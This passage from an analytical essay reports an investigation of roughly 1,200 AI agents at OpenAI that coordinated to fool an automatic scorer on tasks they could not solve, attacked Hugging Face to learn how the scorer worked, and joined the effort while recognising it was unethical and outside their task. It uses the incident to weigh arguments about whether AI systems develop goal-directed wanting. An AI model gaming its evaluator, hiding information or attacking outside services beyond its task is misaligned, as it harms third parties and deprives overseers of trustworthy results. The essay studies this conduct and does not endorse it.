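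Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Without being asked to, the agents spent most of their effort trying to get the automatic scorer to accept solutions to tasks they could not solve. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

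Some of the agents clearly planned. One considered a range of approaches to the problem, gave other agents hundreds of assignments, and tried to stop them from duplicating work. These agents often delegated parts of their assignments. Together, the agents reached some intermediate goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

The agents were far from a well-run organisation, however. They sometimes got in one another's way and fell into disputes. They had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period Wijk and colleagues studied, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The attack also faded once many of the agents' runs had ended.

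This is much better evidence for Soares and Yudkowsky than the single escape by o1 that they cited in their book. Hundreds of agents started from different tasks, met many different obstacles, and kept returning to the same kind of outcome, which is close to Soares's definition of wanting. The developers also had not intended this outcome. More than 90% of the agents that had been communicating for some hours beforehand joined the attack, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

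The sample is not representative. The 1,200 agents were a small part of all those that OpenAI launched, and the ones with impossible tasks had the most reason to look for a workaround. The main model involved was also unreleased, and OpenAI describes it as "highly-persistent". The incident shows that training can produce this kind of persistence, but it is weak evidence of how common such persistence is.

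One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating or hiding information turned out to be useful. That explanation is consistent with Soares's argument, which doesn't depend on the system having a deeper motive.

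Barak and Edelman could reply that the agents' aim was still short-term, since they were trying to get passing scores on tasks that would end within days. People discovered the attack and stopped it. The investigation found no evidence that the agents had goals beyond the test or a longer-term strategy. They compared options for the next few hours and then reacted to what happened, much as people do on long projects.

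Their argument that an AI programmer would not accept a low score on one task to gain on later ones fits less well with one part of the incident. In July, some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could only benefit other agents. The sacrifice was often smaller than it appears, because many of these agents had little time left or believed the scorer would reject their work anyway, but they still spent their remaining effort on an outcome they would never see.
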